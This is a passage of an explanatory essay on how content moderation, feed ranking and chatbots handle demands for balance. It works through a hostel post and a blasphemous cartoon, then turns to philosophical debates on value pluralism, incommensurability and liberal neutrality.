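# Value pluralism and the problem of balance in AI content moderation and recommendation

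## How platforms and chatbots choose what people see, and where balance comes in

Software selects most of what people read online. Social media companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, run programs that remove some posts and rank the rest. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer chatbots, which answer a question in a few paragraphs and so can include only some of the views on an issue. Politicians, regulators and users often ask that these systems be balanced or neutral. But people disagree about which views deserve a place, which disputes have a factual answer and what makes a life good, and the software has to select content even though these disagreements are unresolved.

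Platforms and chatbots select what people see in three ways. Content moderation enforces a platform's rules on speech by removing, labelling or restricting posts or accounts. A recommender system filters and orders content for each user. A chatbot composes an answer that includes some views and omits others. Moderation and recommendation overlap, since a platform can hide a post by ranking it so low that nobody scrolls to it. Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, separates them by the platform's reason for acting. Pushing a post down is moderation if the platform does it because the author broke a rule, in which case the author can ask which rule. It is curation if the post breaks no rule but the platform finds it undesirable.

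Balance means giving opposing views the share of space or weight they are due under some standard. Without a standard, the word has almost no meaning. One standard is equal time and another is time in proportion to public support, and on most issues they lead to different shares.

The demand for balance is older than the internet. In 1949 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, adopted the Fairness Doctrine. It required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, largely because radio frequencies were scarce, and the Commission abandoned it in 1987. In Britain, Parliament imposed a rule of "due impartiality" on commercial television in 1954, and the regulator Ofcom applies a version of it to broadcasters today. "Due" means appropriate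 to the subject and the programme, so a broadcaster does not have to divide its time equally or air every argument.

Both rules are meant for an editor who puts together one programme for everybody. A personalised feed differs from user to user, so nobody can judge its balance by watching it.

### One post, from classifier to chatbot

Suppose a woman writes on Facebook that her town should close its hostel for asylum seekers. She says that crime nearby has doubled since the hostel opened, and that a town owes more to its own people than to strangers. She adds a rude remark about the men who live there. Police records could show whether crime has doubled, but not whether a town owes more to its own people. The remark may or may not break a rule on hate speech.

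A post is first examined by a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a new item belongs to some category, such as hate speech. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model makes the prediction and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Meta calls its possible responses "remove, reduce and inform". Somebody has to decide how confident the model must be before the system acts, and setting that threshold too low or too high leads to mistakes. Meta gives the example of a misleading image about public health. If the technology matches copies of it too loosely, Meta warns, it will take down millions of posts that break no rule, perhaps including a near-identical image in which two changed words have made the headline true. If it matches too strictly, it will miss a plain screenshot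 of the original.

Balance at this step could mean neutrality of treatment, so that an equally rude remark about the people who want the hostel closed gets the same response. It could also mean neutrality of effect, such as removing as many posts from one side as from the other. The two conflict when one side breaks the rules more often. The rule itself can also favor one side. A policy that protects people from insults over their nationality but not their politics will prohibit the remark about the asylum seekers and allow the same remark about their opponents, however evenly the classifier applies it.

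Suppose the model is unsure and sends the post to a reviewer. In 2022 Meta said that reviewers made the final decision in such cases and that its technology learned from each one, so a decision on this post would also have affected how similar posts were handled later. That reviewer is now less likely to be a person. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta expected them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the policies, train and test the systems, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts.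 A decision about one rude remark in a post about a hostel would probably not be among these.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well the new arrangement works. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays employees' complaints to the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, that they take down posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more actual violations. These accounts could both be true, because average accuracy can improve while errors in one language, or on one side of an argument, get worse. Assessing balance therefore requires knowing where the errors fall. Meta also said that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules,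 which addresses complaints about unequal rules but not the question of whose posts are taken down by mistake.

If the post survives moderation, it joins the pool from which the recommender system builds feeds. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. A fast, deliberately loose filter cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for a particular user. A ranking model then scores each candidate. Many systems also re-rank the results by comparing items with one another, so that no one topic or source fills the feed.

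The score is typically a weighted sum, something like

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + other signals

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond to the item in a certain way, such as by sharing or commenting on it. Each w is the weight the company gives that response. The other signals include the credibility of the source.

A made-up example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a given user has a 10 per cent chance of liking the hostel post and an 8 per cent chance of commenting on it. For a local reporter's summary of the police figures, the chances are 20 per cent and 1 per cent. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, the hostel post scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and the summary scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. If comments and likes count equally, the summary ranks higher, with 0.21 against 0.18. The weights can have this effect even if the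 engineers who set them never thought about asylum. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, a 2025 law-review essay on social platforms, notes that Facebook at one point optimised for "meaningful social interactions", YouTube for watch time, and TikTok for a mixture of liking, commenting and watching. The essay treats many such design decisions as unavoidably normative because they embody a view of what a platform is for.

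Balance might apply to each feed, so that a user who sees several posts against the hostel also sees some in its favour, or to the platform as a whole, so that the two sides get similar numbers of views. If the two camps were the same size and viewed posts equally often, a platform could balance total views exactly while showing opponents only posts against the hostel and supporters only posts for it. Balance within a feed is harder to engineer because it depends on the whole list of posts, and a model that scores posts one at a time doesn't assess the list.

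People often complain that a platform's ranking "amplifies" one side. Lazar points out that amplification presupposes a baseline. The baseline could be the average post, the views a post would have had without certain choices by the platform, or its views without any intervention by the platform at all, though Lazar wonders whether that last idea makes sense. His own scale runs from zero, for a post that appears on no user's shortlist of candidates, to one, for a post at the top of every shortlist. The scale measures how far a platform has amplified a post but doesn't settle how far it should.

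Finally, a neighbour asks a chatbot whether the hostel should close, and the chatbot searches the web and finds the post among other material. People can still come across a low-ranked view by scrolling down a feed, but they won't see a view that the chatbot leaves out of its three-paragraph answer.

OpenAI (2025) addresses this situation in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. On factual questions, the model should rely on the evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally present context, such as laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives, without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance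 and evidential support". OpenAI rejects "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. For example, if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes. Nor should the model try to stay neutral by refusing to discuss a polarising topic, because OpenAI considers that an implicit endorsement of the status quo.

In the hostel case, a chatbot following these instructions would check the crime claim against police figures and present both sides of the argument about obligation. But the instructions combine two criteria, acceptance and evidence, which conflict if most of the town believes that crime has doubled and the records show no change. Evidence settles much less about what a town owes to strangers, so the chatbot would have to rely mainly on acceptance, and OpenAI's wording does not specify whether that means acceptance in the town, the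 country or the world.

Anthropic similarly wants its chatbot Claude to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, to describe each side in terms that side would accept, and to prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones. The last of these aims applies early in the hostel case, since people who disagree about the hostel often disagree about whether to call its residents refugees, asylum seekers or illegal immigrants.

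These are statements of intent, and other companies can change what the neighbour reads. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It also explains that objectivity is a default which explicit instructions can override, including those from developers who build products on the model. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter rule.

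### Accuracy, diversity and freedom of expression

People who ask for balance often want one of several neighbouring things, and a system can supply those without being balanced.

Accuracy is a property of single claims, so a chatbot could give the neighbour ten true statements about the hostel, all of them unfavourable, and pass any fact-check. It could also satisfy an equal-time standard but create false balance, by giving a wrong crime figure and the correct one a paragraph each, as if the evidence for them were equal.

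Diversity requires only that items differ, whether in topic, source, format or viewpoint. Stray and colleagues note that engineers often measure it by how similar the items are to one another. A feed with football, recipes and the woman's post is diverse by that measure, even though it contains only one opinion about the hostel.

Even a deliberate effort to increase political diversity falls short of balance. Stray and colleagues describe how a large company might make such an effort in a news feed. A team first looks into unintended consequences, including the risk that people shown opposing views will reject them. It then asks human raters a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" and trains a model to predict their answers. The team adds that prediction to the ranking and tests the change on a small group of users. If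 engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate whether the added diversity is worth the loss. If the company keeps the change, the team limits how much later changes may weaken its effect.

This procedure doesn't specify how much room each perspective should get, and the word "constructive" excludes some contributions, quite possibly including the hostel post. The plan is also based on the assumptions that users currently see too little variety and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for both mixed. Studies they review found that news personalisation does not seem to produce a less diverse selection than human editors do, and that social media users see a wider range of news sources than non-users but also more partisan ones.

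Lazar defends freedom of expression as a basic right but argues that, at least as a right against interference, it does not determine how a platform should distribute attention. A person needs little or no help to express herself, but to communicate online she needs an audience and an intermediary to carry the message. A right not to be stopped does not entitle her to either. A platform could therefore respect everyone's freedom of expression and still have an almost unlimited choice of arrangements for who reaches whom. The platform must choose one. Lazar compares it to an authority that must decide what language a community will speak and can adjust that language at will. Telling such an authority not to intervene gives it no guidance, because every option is an intervention.

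Some theories of free expression also count the interests of listeners and bystanders. Lazar allows that these theories may help more, but thinks their most plausible versions are not strictly about freedom, or not only about expression. He is convincing on the main point, that the woman whose post ranks low has not lost her right to speak. He also observes that a single platform controls only whether a message reaches a particular audience, not whether it reaches some audience. That is less reassuring if nearly everyone in the town discusses local affairs on Facebook, because they are the audience she needs.

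### What a standard of balance has to settle

A rule for how the classifier, the ranking model and the chatbot should be balanced about the hostel would have to specify which views count. Closing it and keeping it open are obvious candidates. Some residents will also want it moved to the next town, and a few will want its occupants driven out by force. Including the proposal to move it in a summary but leaving out the call for violence requires some criterion for which views are entitled to representation.

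The rule would also have to specify how neutrality applies to facts and to values. OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models to treat settled facts differently from open moral questions. The woman's post mixes facts and values, as political argument usually does, so someone has to separate them before applying those instructions. More capable models may get better at checking the crime figures, but OpenAI holds that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics and values.

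Another question is whether an algorithm can be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning people's views of what makes a life worth living. One neighbour may prize loyalty to her hometown, and another may regard hospitality to strangers as a religious duty. They could agree on every police statistic and still want different things from the town and from the feed where they argue about it. A third may think a good life involves very little arguing online, and a ranking formula that rewards comments already works against him.

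## Value pluralism and how it differs from disagreement and relativism

Value pluralism is the claim that there are several basic values, that they conflict, and that none is the measure of all the others. It would explain how two neighbours who agree about the crime figures can still disagree about the hostel, possibly without either being mistaken. If loyalty to one's town and hospitality to strangers are both basic values, then each neighbour is right about something.

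A blasphemous cartoon is a simpler example, because less of the dispute is about facts. A cartoonist posts a drawing on Instagram that mocks the founder of a religion. Thousands of believers report it as a desecration. The cartoonist replies that people must be free to ridicule what others hold sacred. A moderator has to keep the drawing up or take it down.

### Berlin and Williams on choices that involve a loss

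Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which he first gave as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, has influenced the modern debate most. Berlin began by observing that if people agreed about the ends of life, only questions about means would remain, and those could be "settled by experts or machines". Later in the lecture he gave a reason to think that politics will never reach that point. People disagree about ends, but the ends themselves also conflict. A society cannot maximize both equality and individual liberty, even if every member wants both.

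Berlin argued mostly from experience. He saw no proof that all genuine values must fit together in some final harmony, as philosophers from Plato to the followers of Marx had assumed. Without such proof, he thought, we have to go by what we observe, which is that justice conflicts with generosity and public loyalties with private ones. He also rejected a single scale for grading values, because it would make moral decision an operation "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

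Berlin wanted people to describe the resulting losses honestly. Someone who gives up liberty for justice may be right to do so, but she has less liberty, and he thought it confused to say that she has gained another kind of liberty. Similarly, a platform that removes the cartoon out of respect for believers may be right, but it has reduced freedom of expression, unless the removal lets others speak who would otherwise have kept silent.

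In *Conflicts of values* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams endorsed Berlin's view and concluded that we cannot conceive of a situation in which all conflict between values has ended and nothing of value has been lost. Williams and Michael Stocker also used regret as evidence for pluralism. According to their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains it, a person can make the right choice and still reasonably regret the option she rejected. That regret would be strange if the options differed only in how much of one valuable thing they contained, since nobody has reason to regret taking more of it.

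Williams worried that a pluralist who only defends the variety of values could become "a rueful spectator of political change" that other people bring about for narrower reasons. A moderator cannot remain a spectator, because doing nothing leaves the cartoon up.

### Options that nobody can rank

Pluralists often add that basic values are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common scale. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". One is that we can sometimes say that one option is better than another but not by how much. Another is that we sometimes cannot rank the options at all, because neither is better and they are not equally good. A ranking formula that adds up weighted scores requires a measure of how much better one item is than another. A moderator deciding whether to keep a post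 needs to know only which option is better, but the options may be impossible to rank.

The best-known argument that rankings sometimes fail uses an example from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. A person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, just as a gram added to one side tips a level pair of scales. But the small improvement doesn't seem to decide the matter. Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument and gives it a general form, in which A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

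- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- So A and B are not equally good, since otherwise A+ would be better than B.

The argument applies to the cartoon. The moderator might think that neither keeping nor removing it is better, and then learn that it would amuse a few dozen more people than she had expected. If the two options had been exactly tied, keeping it would now be better. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could settle the question.

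Philosophers disagree about what this argument proves. Some think that one option is better, or that they are equal, and we just don't know which. John Broome and others think "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so borderline cases have no determinate answer. Defenders of this view point out that everyone already accepts vagueness, so we don't need a more mysterious explanation. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but critics have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on.

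Chang thinks that two things can compare in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but they worked in such different fields that it would be wrong to call them equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and the next, and eventually with Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument is a version of the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

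Who is right affects what the moderator should do. If she is merely ignorant of which option is better, she should find out more. If "better" is vague, the company can stipulate where the line falls, as a legislature sets a voting age. If keeping and removing the cartoon are on a par, neither more information nor a sharper definition will reveal a best option. On an analysis by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. Two moderators could then make opposite decisions without either being mistaken. The platform would still have a reason to make them decide alike, since users expect similar posts to get similar treatment, but that reason doesn't favour one decision over the other.

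### Relativism, disagreement and the burdens of judgement

Berlin denied that he was a relativist, although his pluralism can sound like relativism, the view that a value judgement is true only relative to the standards of some person or culture. In a passage that *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007) reproduces, he rejects the idea that people who prefer kindness differ from people who prefer concentration camps in the same way that people who like coffee with milk differ from those who like it without. He thought that the number of values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human is finite: "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26".

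A relativist would say that the cartoon is wrong by the believers' standards and permissible by the cartoonist's, and that there is no further question of who is right. A pluralist would say that reverence and the freedom to mock are both valuable, whichever of them a person cares about. She can also say that some motives have no value, so if someone shares the cartoon because he wants the believers driven out of the country, she need not count his hatred as a value to weigh. If the platform hides the cartoon in one country and shows it in another, a relativist moderator can justify this by saying that it followed two sets of standards, while a pluralist moderator can ask whether either decision sacrificed too much.

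Disagreement differs from both pluralism and relativism because it is a fact about people. A survey could measure how many users in each country want the cartoon removed, but not whether there are many basic values or one. People may disagree because one side is wrong, and they may all agree and still face a conflict of values. A devout moderator who loves satire could feel torn about the cartoon even if nobody else objected to the decision. Berlin's remark about experts and machines therefore needs a qualification. Agreement on a list of ends would make moderation a technical problem only if people also agreed on what to do when those ends conflict.

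In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions. His answer was what he called the burdens of judgement, most of which appear in the dispute over the cartoon. The evidence on whether such drawings encourage attacks on believers is complex. People who agree about which considerations are relevant may weigh them differently. Concepts such as "insult" have borderline cases. A person's whole experience affects her judgement, and someone who grew up in a persecuted minority may see the cartoon differently from someone who grew up under religious censors. Moral considerations of different kinds support both sides. Finally, no set of institutions has room for every value, so people must choose among values.

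That last burden resembles Berlin's view, but a person could accept most of the others while believing that every moral question has a single right answer that is hard to find. Rawls wanted to leave that possibility open because he sought political principles that people with different philosophies could accept. On his account, if the disagreement is reasonable, a moderator should not dismiss people who object to her decision as ignorant or biased, and she has cause to look for reasons they could accept. If Berlin's pluralism is true, she should admit that her decision involves a moral loss, even if nobody objects to it.

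### From many values to neutrality

The argument from pluralism to neutrality has more steps than it seems to. The short version is that many values are real and none outranks the rest, so no authority may favour one way of life.

1. There are many basic values, and no single value underlies them all.
2. None of these values outranks the rest.
3. Ways of life differ in which of these values they pursue and in what order.
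4. So no way of life is better than the others.
5. An authority may favour a way of life only if it is better than the others.
6. So no authority may favour one way of life.

The conclusion is that an authority should not base a rule on the superiority of one conception of the good, a requirement called neutrality of justification. Under this requirement, a platform may not remove the cartoon on the ground that a reverent life is better than an irreverent one, or keep it on the opposite ground. It may still remove the cartoon for other reasons, such as preventing violence.

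#### The monist's answer

Monists reject the argument at the start because they think one basic value underlies all the others. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, describes several monist views of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists say that only pleasure does. Desire theorists say our lives go better when we get what we want, and perfectionists say they go better when we develop distinctively human abilities. If the only thing that matters is how much welfare people have, a moderator only has to ask whether they will have more of it with the cartoon or without it. Freedom of expression and respect for believers would count as means to welfare.

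Monists also have a reply to the argument from regret. Heathwood discusses Stocker's example of choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Someone who correctly chooses the beach may regret missing the discussion, whereas nobody who chooses a large chocolate milkshake regrets missing the medium one. Pluralists say this is because the beach and the discussion offer different values. But a hedonist can reply that they offer very different pleasures, and that missing one kind of pleasure is enough to make regret reasonable. Heathwood concludes that this type of argument gives no special support to the view that many kinds of thing are good. A more direct argument for that view uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of convincing, pleasant illusions. Many people think such a life would be worse than an ordinary one, which suggests that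 pleasure is not the only good. Desire theorists can agree and remain monists, since most people want to do things, not merely feel as if they are doing them.

This reply defends monism by no longer treating pleasure as the single value, and the choice between monist theories matters to the moderator. A believer might want nobody to mock his prophet but never learn that the cartoon exists. A hedonist would say the cartoon did not harm him. On a simple desire theory, his life has gone slightly worse, because something he wanted did not happen. A company that promised to maximise welfare would have to choose between these theories, and people with different conceptions of the good would disagree about the choice.

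Having one basic value doesn't guarantee a usable scale either. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127 or 1,077, would equal the pleasure of hearing a Beethoven symphony. Monists can reply that a rough comparison is often enough. If a post would terrify thousands of people and mildly amuse three, comparing the effects on welfare gives a clear answer, though most pluralists would reach the same one. Monism has few contemporary defenders, as Blum notes, but that doesn't show it is false. If it is true, this argument for neutrality fails, and a monist who wants platforms to be neutral must show that neutrality promotes welfare.

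#### From values to ways of life

George Crowder (1998), in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, denies that if no value outranks the others, it follows that no way of life is better than the others. If two communities both value reverence, family and learning, but one of them also tortures heretics, we can call that one worse without ranking reverence against learning. Pluralists can therefore criticise a way of life that sacrifices some values for no gain in others. But they have no general reason to rank a decent religious life below a decent secular one, which is the comparison that matters for the cartoon.

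#### Whether pluralism supports toleration

The argument also assumes that an authority may favour a way of life only if it is better than the others, which doesn't follow from pluralism. Berlin tried to make the connection through freedom of choice, writing that pluralism entails a measure of "negative" liberty, or freedom from interference by other people. He thought people value the freedom to choose so highly because ultimate values conflict and they have to choose between them. But this doesn't show that each individual should choose, since a church or a government could choose for everyone. Berlin also did not treat liberty as supreme. He observed that people who attack censorship laws and people who defend them both rely on some view of what human beings fundamentally need, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to decide what to do with the cartoon without such a view.

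John Gray, a British political philosopher who wrote a book on Berlin, thinks pluralism undermines the case for liberalism. According to Crowder, Gray objects that reason can rank incommensurable values only in particular cases, yet liberals promote certain values in general. The same objection applies to neutrality. A neutral authority may protect individual choice and civil peace, but it gives up the chance to build a society around a shared faith. If no value outranks the rest, choice and peace do not always outrank a shared faith. Gray concludes that liberalism is one form of life among others, with no special claim on our reason. He thinks pluralism supports only a modus vivendi, an arrangement that allows different ways of life to coexist and that can take various forms.

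William Galston, an American political theorist, defends liberalism from pluralist premises. He thinks that because there are many incommensurable goods, people should be free to live as they choose so long as they don't harm others in certain ways. Richard Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, replies that incommensurability is not a reason for toleration. The idea of parity helps show why. If a religious life and a secular life are on a par, a government that pushes people from one into the other has not given them a worse life, so what it does is objectionable only if coercion is wrong for some other reason. And if it is rationally permissible to prefer either life, the government makes no error in preferring one.

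In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), Galston gives another reason, a presumption in favour of letting individuals and groups live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning, which he calls expressive liberty. Pluralism supports this presumption because it means an authority cannot override it by declaring its preferred way of life best for everyone. This is a better argument than the one from pluralism alone, but it rests mainly on expressive liberty, and Gray can ask why that should usually prevail over other values. On Galston's view, a platform would probably keep the cartoon up but let a religious group ban it from its own forum.

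Crowder once argued against deriving liberalism from pluralism, but in 1998 he held that Gray's objection works only against some traditional defences of liberalism, and that pluralism may provide a rational basis for liberalism. His book *The Problem of Value Pluralism* (2019) argues that reflecting on the concept of pluralism supports a diversity of values, personal autonomy and inclusive democracy. On this view, if there are many real values, a society that makes room for more of them is to that extent better, and people who must choose between them need to be able to judge for themselves. Gray could object that some valuable ways of life flourish only where diversity is limited. But even if Crowder is right, he has defended liberalism at the expense of neutrality, because an authority that promotes autonomy favours people who question their traditions over people who think a good life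 consists in obeying them. Raz, another pluralist who valued autonomy, rejected neutrality outright.

Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, offers a more practical reply to Gray. He thinks that in a modern society any tolerable modus vivendi would be more liberal than Gray expects. This is plausible for a platform that both the cartoonist and the believers use every day, because each side has an interest in rules it could live with if the other side were in charge. But support for such rules would depend on circumstances, since a group strong enough to impose its own way of life would have less reason to accept them.

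Land and Helfer (2022), in *Value Pluralism and Human Rights in Content Moderation*, propose such an arrangement. They explain that under human rights law, a state's restriction on speech must have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate, but states may balance expression against dignity or equality in different ways. Where states could reasonably reach different decisions, they want platforms to let users choose which norms apply to their own feeds. In Germany, for example, users could block insults instead of the state trying to prosecute nearly every insult online. A believer could similarly block the cartoon while other people continued to see it. That would satisfy someone who only wants to avoid seeing his prophet mocked, but it would do little for someone who thinks the mockery is wrong whether or not he sees it.

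## Neutrality between ways of life

A platform that lets each user block whatever offends him seems neutral between the cartoonist and the believer. Philosophers have argued for decades about what this kind of neutrality requires, mostly with governments in mind. Arneson explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) that its supporters see it as religious tolerance applied more widely. They think that if a state should not take sides between churches, it should not take sides in other controversies about what makes a life worth living. Arneson, who subtitled his paper "An autopsy", thinks the idea has failed, and many philosophers agree. But defenders and critics have often meant different things by "neutrality".

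### Reasons, treatment and effects

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls considered the idea that a state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another (quoted in Fisher et al., 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*). A comprehensive doctrine is a person's general view of life and of right and wrong, such as Catholicism. Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in this sense, but he did not expect it to make all doctrines equally successful. The institutions of any just society will influence which doctrines gain followers. He considered it futile to try to cancel that influence, and he agreed with Berlin that no social world is without loss.

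Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, drew a similar contrast when he answered critics who said liberal states are biased towards individualistic ways of life. Free speech and free association let people compare ways of life and abandon the ones they dislike, so a state that protects these freedoms will not leave every way of life equally popular. Liberals who value these freedoms therefore cannot want neutrality of effect. Kymlicka thought they want neutrality of justification, which restricts the reasons for a policy and not its results.

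Patten argues in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) that this requirement is too easy to satisfy. A government might establish an official church simply because it expects citizens to respect a state that shares the majority's religion, without believing that the church's teachings are true or that its members live well. That reason is neutral, yet an established church is the standard example of a state taking sides. Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost no policy satisfies it.

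Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good to the same extent. A state violates it by taxing the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in another at 25 per cent, even if the difference doesn't change how many people follow either. A town satisfies it by opening a field to any team that signs up, even if many residents want to play softball and too few want to play cricket for a game.

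The same policy can be neutral under one of these definitions and not under another. For example, a video service might have users who include devout families, hobbyists and political activists. The families watch short sermons and child-safe programmes, the hobbyists watch forty-minute films about restoring old looms, and the activists post clips all day about current events in parliament. The baseline for effects in the table is each group's share of viewing last year.

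| Policy and reason | Justification | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all videos by predicted minutes watched, to sell more advertising | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral: long hobby films gain viewers |
| Give the largest church a permanent row on the home page, to stop its members from cancelling | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral: the church gains viewers |
| Limit every account to two uploads a day, because the managers think quiet study is a better life than political agitation | Not neutral | Neutral | Not neutral: activists lose viewers |
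| Promote any group that has lost viewers until it recovers its share, to keep all the groups as customers | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |

Someone could dispute the verdict that ranking by minutes watched is neutral in treatment, because Patten needs a measure of help that doesn't depend on results, and a video service has no obvious one. A philanthropist can use money, giving two projects either equal sums or whatever sums would make them equally successful. For a video service, the policy is neutral if help means applying the same formula to everyone, but if help means places on the home page, the formula gives more of it to the hobbyists.

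Justification and effect can also be hard to separate. *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry, 2011) discusses the philosopher Michael Pendlebury's point that a neutral reason for a policy can reasonably carry less weight with a group that the policy harms. Suppose the managers learn that ranking by minutes watched has halved the audience for sermons. Advertising revenue is still a neutral reason to keep the ranking, but the families can reasonably ask for a better reason.

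Patten describes several ways to treat people neutrally, and the video service could use all of them. It could apply a few general rules and otherwise leave users to find what they like. It could provide what nearly everyone needs, such as captions and protection from spam, just as a city sends the same fire engines to a synagogue as to any other building. Or it could help each group differently, with parental controls for the families, chapter markers for the hobbyists and event listings for the activists.

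Helping each group in its own way is the hardest approach to apply fairly. De Vries (2020) argues that attempts to even out the advantages a state gives to different ways of life fail to respect citizens as moral equals. One difficulty is deciding whether to treat groups or individuals equally. If a service gives one row on its home page to a hundred bell-ringers and another to a hundred thousand activists, it treats the groups equally but gives each bell-ringer far more help than each activist.

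### Raz on baselines and degrees

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that neutrality is often impossible even to identify. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out his reasoning. Raz counted someone as neutral, in the main sense, only if she helps or hinders the parties equally and does so because the effect on them will be equal. He also thought that neutralists had to care about both people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold and the chances that they would adopt one ideal instead of another. A filter on the video service might help devout parents live as they already do, while making their children less likely to take up another way of life.

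Raz's main example was a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country. Suppose it could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one of them was short of. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying that country to stay neutral. Yet most people would say that this would have broken its neutrality. Whether an action is neutral therefore depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare the result. Raz claimed that there are always several baselines, that they lead to conflicting judgements, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one.

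Invented figures for the video service illustrate the problem, which also came up when Lazar tried to define amplification. Last year the families' videos received 20 per cent of all viewing, the hobbyists' 30 per cent and the activists' 50 per cent. After a change to the ranking, the shares are 25, 35 and 40. Compared with last year, the activists have lost ten points and the other two groups have gained five each. But suppose activists make up only 30 per cent of users, families 30 per cent and hobbyists 40 per cent. Compared with those shares, the activists still have ten points too many and the other groups each have five too few.

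The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that expectations can serve as the baseline. Somalia and Ethiopia went to war with some idea of who would supply them, so Uruguay did not hinder either by doing what both expected. Iwasa answers that people in the same circumstances can have different rational expectations. Sadurski's reply is even weaker for a platform, because users' expectations come largely from how the platform treated them before. Activists who have had half of all viewing for years will expect to keep it, however they got it.

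Sadurski had more success with another of Raz's arguments. Raz distinguished between refusing to sell weapons to either side in a war and refusing to help either side with anything useful, including food. He thought a state would need the broader kind of neutrality towards conceptions of the good, because people use almost everything they have to try to live well. Sadurski pointed out that many disputes are narrower. People who disagree about banning obscene books can agree on what the dispute is about, and a state can try to be neutral on that alone. Similarly, the video service could try to be neutral about age limits without working out whether its playback controls are more useful to hobbyists than to activists.

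Neutrality can also be unfair. Raz borrowed an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to intervene in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Raz concluded that someone who wants a fair contest sometimes has no reason to be neutral. A service that promotes a village congregation and a professionally run campaign equally is in the father's position.

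Iwasa adds a numerical argument. Suppose one viewer wants two political videos on the home page and another wants twelve. Seven is equally far from both. If a third viewer wants exactly seven, showing seven favours him, and no number is equally far from all three. Showing a thousand would be closer to neutral in a mathematical sense, because it would disappoint everybody almost equally. This argument works against a single home page for all users, but personalised feeds can avoid the problem by giving each viewer the number he wants. The service still needs common rules about what anyone may upload.

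*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper about conflicting ideals in AI design, points out that Raz allowed neutrality to be "a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues have since used this idea to propose ways for chatbots to approximate political neutrality. Iwasa, by contrast, reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The idea of degrees doesn't help people agree on a baseline, but once they have agreed on one, they can say that a small boost for sermons departs from neutrality less than a large one.

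### Promoting good lives

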